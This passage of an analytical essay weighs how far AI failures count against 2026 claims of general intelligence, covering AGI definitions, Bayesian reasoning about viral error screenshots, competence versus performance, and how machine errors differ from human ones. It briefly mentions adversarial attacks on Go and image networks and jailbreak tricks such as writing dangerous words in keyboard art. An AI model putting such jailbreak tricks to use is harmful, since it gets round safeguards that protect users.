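Either the second or the third claim can be the stricter one, depending on the task. If typical people solve a hard logic problem 10% of the time, a model that solves it 20% of the time does better but is still far from dependable. On a task that people get right 99.9% of the time, such as saying which of two dogs is bigger, a model could succeed 99% of the time and still do worse than a typical person.

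Much of the dispute in *Nature* is between people arguing about different rows of the table. Chen and colleagues argue mainly for the first two, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly deny the third, so both could be right. GPT-6 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam are a small example. The model got at least one of 16 answers right in every family of questions, but all 16 right in only 83.4% of families.

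Marcus once defined AGI as requiring reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". To argue that a model falls short of this definition, critics have to show that it is less reliable than people on the same tasks. A collection of absurd answers does not show that, because it omits how many questions the model was asked and how people did on them.

Each claim also needs to specify the range of tasks it covers. One task at which a model always fails refutes the claim that it can do everything a person can, but not the claim that it can do almost everything. Walsh's example of the eight-year-old would refute a claim to have matched *all* human abilities. Chen and colleagues claim a match only for almost all of them, and Brockman didn't say which he meant.

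### What published definitions allow

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to make claims of general intelligence measurable. Their paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. An "Emerging" AGI is at least equal to an unskilled person on most cognitive tasks. A "Competent" one matches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. In September 2023 the researchers placed the leading language models at "Emerging", the lowest of these levels.

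Their rules about failure are in tension. They write that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, we need only find tasks that people can typically do and it can't adequately perform. Read strictly, this means a few childish failures would be enough to rule a system out. But they also expect the pass mark to be very high without reaching 100%, because individual people are inconsistent too. They add that beyond some point, any undiscovered failures will be too unusual to matter in practice.

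The second rule fits their definitions better, since every level refers to most tasks. Suppose a model must succeed at 95% of 1,000 tasks that represent what people do. It can fail 50 of them, so it could still pass despite a list of 30 absurd failures from social media. But if it failed 30 tasks in a random sample of 100, it would almost certainly be below the pass mark.

Comparing models with percentiles of people also makes easy tasks hard to pass. Suppose 60% of adults make no mistakes when they count 20 small groups of objects. A model that gets 19 right is below the median adult at counting, even if it is better at physics than most physicists. This is a reason to look at the size of the gap as well as the rank.

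Morris and colleagues treat some persistent failures as important. They rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it drew better than most people, but it missed the next level because it tended to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers. They also rejected Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument, on the grounds that a model does not perform well enough if it can do mathematics or programming but is not reliably correct. They expect an AGI to know when to ask for help. Under that requirement, a wrong answer counts against a model if it is given confidently, but may not if it comes with a suitable warning.

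*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares models with a well-educated adult, using tests modelled on those that psychologists give to people. A system must score 100% to count as an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though both models are now out of date. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories.

An occasional slip would lower a model's score only slightly on this scale, but a missing ability would keep it below 100% however well it did elsewhere. That is a reasonable way to treat the two kinds of failure. The researchers' decision to switch off external notes and databases during the memory test is more debatable, since people use notebooks. Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also lists aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match, so it also shows a gap in one ability.

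OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Miscounting letters hardly matters under that definition unless it spoils somebody's work. Failures in tests of work are more relevant. AGI Society lists several of OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The model still fails often on these tests, but without human scores on the same tasks, we can't tell whether people would do better.

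### How much one failure should change our minds

Imagine two kinds of system. An able one gets 2% of easy questions wrong, and an unable one gets 30% wrong. (These rates are invented, and real systems don't divide so neatly.) We pick an easy question at random, and the system in front of us answers it wrongly. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{unable}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{able}\mid\text{error})}=\frac{P(\text{unable})}{P(\text{able})}\times\frac{0.30}{0.02}.$$

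The error makes the odds that the system is unable 15 times higher. If we had thought it equally likely to be able or unable, we should now be about 94% confident that it is unable. Even if we had been 90% confident that it was able, the chance that it is unable would now be about 63%. It is therefore reasonable for people to take a silly mistake seriously if they came across it by chance and have little other evidence.

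Right answers are also evidence, though each counts for less than an error. An able system is right 98% of the time and an unable one 70%, so each right answer multiplies the odds that the system is able by 1.4, and about eight right answers cancel one error. If a system makes two errors on 100 random questions, the evidence therefore favours ability by nearly a trillion to one.

Now suppose that we see only a screenshot of a failure, and that whoever posted it had tried $n$ questions and would have posted any error. The screenshot tells us only that there was at least one. Its weight is

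$$\frac{1-0.70^{\,n}}{1-0.98^{\,n}},$$

which falls quickly as $n$ grows:

| Questions tried | Chance of at least one error, able system | Unable system | Odds in favour of "unable" multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| 10 | 18% | 97% | 5.3 |
| 100 | 87% | nearly 100% | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1.00 |

People have billions of conversations with chatbots, and the strangest answers spread furthest. In a billion easy questions, the able system would make 20 million errors and the unable one 300 million. Both would produce more screenshots than anyone could read, so the existence of a screenshot barely helps distinguish them. Walsh's prediction was very safe because even a far better system would make some silly mistakes among so many questions, and thousands of people were looking for them.

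A failure becomes informative again if the person who found it reports how many questions they tried. If the first random question produces an error, the odds in favour of "unable" rise 15-fold. But if the first error comes on the 20th question, the whole record favours "able" by about 40 to one, because an unable system would rarely get 19 in a row right. The same absurd answer can therefore be evidence of weakness or part of a record that suggests strength, depending on how many correct answers came before it.

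All of this assumes random questions and independent errors. Questions written to confuse the systems will raise both error rates, perhaps by different amounts. Strong models also tend to fail the same question repeatedly, so ten wrong answers to one question are little more evidence than one wrong answer.

### What a pattern of failures adds

Suppose a tester suspects that a model can't count small repeated parts, such as the teeth of a comb in a drawing. The tester writes 20 new counting questions, and the model gets 15 wrong. A model that gets 2% of all questions wrong would almost never miss that many, and even one that gets 30% wrong would do so only about once in 23,000 such tests. Neither overall error rate explains the result, so we need another hypothesis, that the model has a gap at this particular task.

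Failures that a tester predicted before seeing them are stronger evidence of a gap in a system's abilities than any number of unrelated screenshots. KataGo, the superhuman Go program, kept losing to variations of the ring attack after its developers had trained it against the original. Those repeated losses established a gap in its play, which one lost game could not have done.

A gap refutes the claim that a model can do a particular task or, if the model fails only sometimes, the claim that it does the task reliably. To test a broader claim, we need to know how common gaps are. If researchers pick 50 kinds of task at random and find gaps in three, they can estimate that about 6% of kinds of task have gaps, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 17%. Whether a model with that many gaps can do "almost all" tasks depends partly on how "almost all" is defined. If the researchers had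 found the same three gaps by searching for weaknesses, they couldn't estimate how common gaps are.

### Missing abilities and obstacles to showing them

Even a consistent failure may not mean that an ability is missing. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and psychology. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. A native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the right form, whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

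Psychologists distinguish a missing ability from a failure to show it by removing obstacles. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this could be poor control of their hands. When researchers instead showed babies objects that seemed to float, the babies stared at them for longer, as if surprised. The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one of them sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

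Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. One group tested people and a network on cropped pictures, using people's results to choose the crops. It claimed that people recognise a picture until the crop shrinks to a critical size and then suddenly can't, whereas the network's accuracy declines gradually. When other researchers used the network's own results to choose the crops, its accuracy dropped suddenly too.

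GPT-6 Astra provides a newer example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. According to AGI Society, the model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The weights were the same, so many of the failures in the first test must have come from losing its earlier reasoning. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a suspicion among independent researchers that the model's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That would be a different matter. Letting a model keep its own notes removes an obstacle, but a prompt tailored to the puzzles could supply part of the solution. (ARC Prize, which runs the test, does not regard the result as proof of AGI.)

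Extra reasoning provides a similar test on easy questions. It removed most of Gemini 4 Carbon's errors on text and symbols in Humanity's First Exam but hardly any on pictures. The model probably had the ability to avoid the text and symbol errors but failed to use it, while its errors on pictures seem to reflect a more basic limitation.

Without such a check, the distinction can become an excuse for any failure. Firestone gives a case in which it doesn't excuse the failure. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same or different, which is trivial for people. All nine did little or no better than guessing, although they easily learned other relations, such as whether one shape was inside another. Poor visual acuity couldn't explain the failure, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. These networks are old,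 but the reasoning still applies. If a system keeps failing after testers have removed the plausible obstacles, that is good evidence that it lacks some underlying ability.

Competence supports only the first of the four claims. People who rely on a model's answers need it to perform well in actual use, and an ability that appears only under better conditions doesn't help them.

### How machine errors differ from human ones

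Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI errors differ from human ones more in their strangeness than in their number or severity. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, in clusters, and with some awareness of their ignorance. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong and may admit to being bad at calculus. They write that a language model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and be equally confident about both.

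The contrast has since become less sharp. The strongest models' errors cluster in some areas, such as judging positions and counting objects in pictures. Some models also decline to answer far more often when they don't know. But the results of Humanity's First Exam show that the clusters still aren't where a person would expect.

This affects how we should read a single error. If an attentive adult can't count four mugs, we would expect them to have serious difficulty with much else, so a high figure like 30% for the "unable" hypothesis seems natural. For a model, failing to count mugs is weak evidence about whether it can prove a theorem. An observer who applies the human pattern to models will therefore conclude too much from both silly mistakes and brilliant successes.

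Strange errors do matter for dependability. Hospitals count surgical instruments and companies use double-entry bookkeeping to catch mistakes that people often make. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI needs its own checks, some of which would be useless with people, such as asking the same question many times in slightly different words. Until such checks exist, a model with the same error rate as an employee may be harder to supervise.

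People may also share some of the failures that seem least human, such as misreading a picture after tiny alterations. Firestone points out that some alterations are too small to change the image on an ordinary screen, so people have had no chance to be misled by them. In one experiment, researchers designed alterations to fool networks whose input first passed through a model of the human retina. An altered picture of a cat also looked rather like a dog to people, who often called it one after a brief glimpse. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that subtle changes designed to mislead networks also influenced people's judgements, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

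Other evidence comes from meaningless-looking patterns that networks confidently label as objects. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose a label from a short list, because the network can also only choose among given labels. People agreed with the network more often than chance. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. It dropped to near chance with controls for the choice of images and labels.

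So people are not immune, but a slight bias, or an error after a brief glimpse, is much milder than a network's confident mistake about a picture that it can examine in full. Similarly, Schneier and Sanders note that some jailbreaks of language models resemble tricks that work on people, such as claiming that a request is a joke, while others would not fool a person, such as drawing the dangerous words with keyboard characters.

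### The objection that models only seem to understand

Some critics would reject the 2026 claims of general intelligence even if models stopped making mistakes. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do, but that we can explain what language models do by the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci would call a machine generally intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

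In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that behaviour alone never settles whether something is intelligent. He uses an old thought experiment about a gigantic table that lists a sensible reply to every possible message. The table could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and Maudlin considers it sound reasoning, not prejudice, to take that into account.

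Such a table couldn't physically exist, because 10,000 words allow $10^{80}$ possible messages of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this but says the example only needs to be possible in principle. The size still matters for real models. A language model is vastly smaller than the table and answers messages that nobody has written before, so it must compute its answers in a way that takes far less storage. This means the model isn't such a table, though it doesn't prove that the model understands anything.

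Vannacci's argument is also weak, because knowing that a developer trained a network to predict tokens does not tell us what the network learned to do in order to predict them. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the original commentary, says that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. And if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci would answer that we got the concept of intelligence from people, so they don't have to pass a test to qualify. That exempts people from the test but gives no reason to think it is the right test for machines.

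Morris and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining AGI in terms of what a system can do, whatever process it uses. The objection about understanding doesn't apply under that definition. But good results alone can't establish that a system is intelligent for anyone who thinks intelligence requires a certain kind of process.

Failures matter to this dispute only as evidence of how models reach their answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident ratings. Models' answers to altered riddles are similar evidence, because a model that gives the solution to the famous version is recalling it instead of working from the altered text. Such findings can show that a model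 used a poor method to reach a particular answer, but not that it reaches every answer that way, since the same models also solve problems they can't have memorised.
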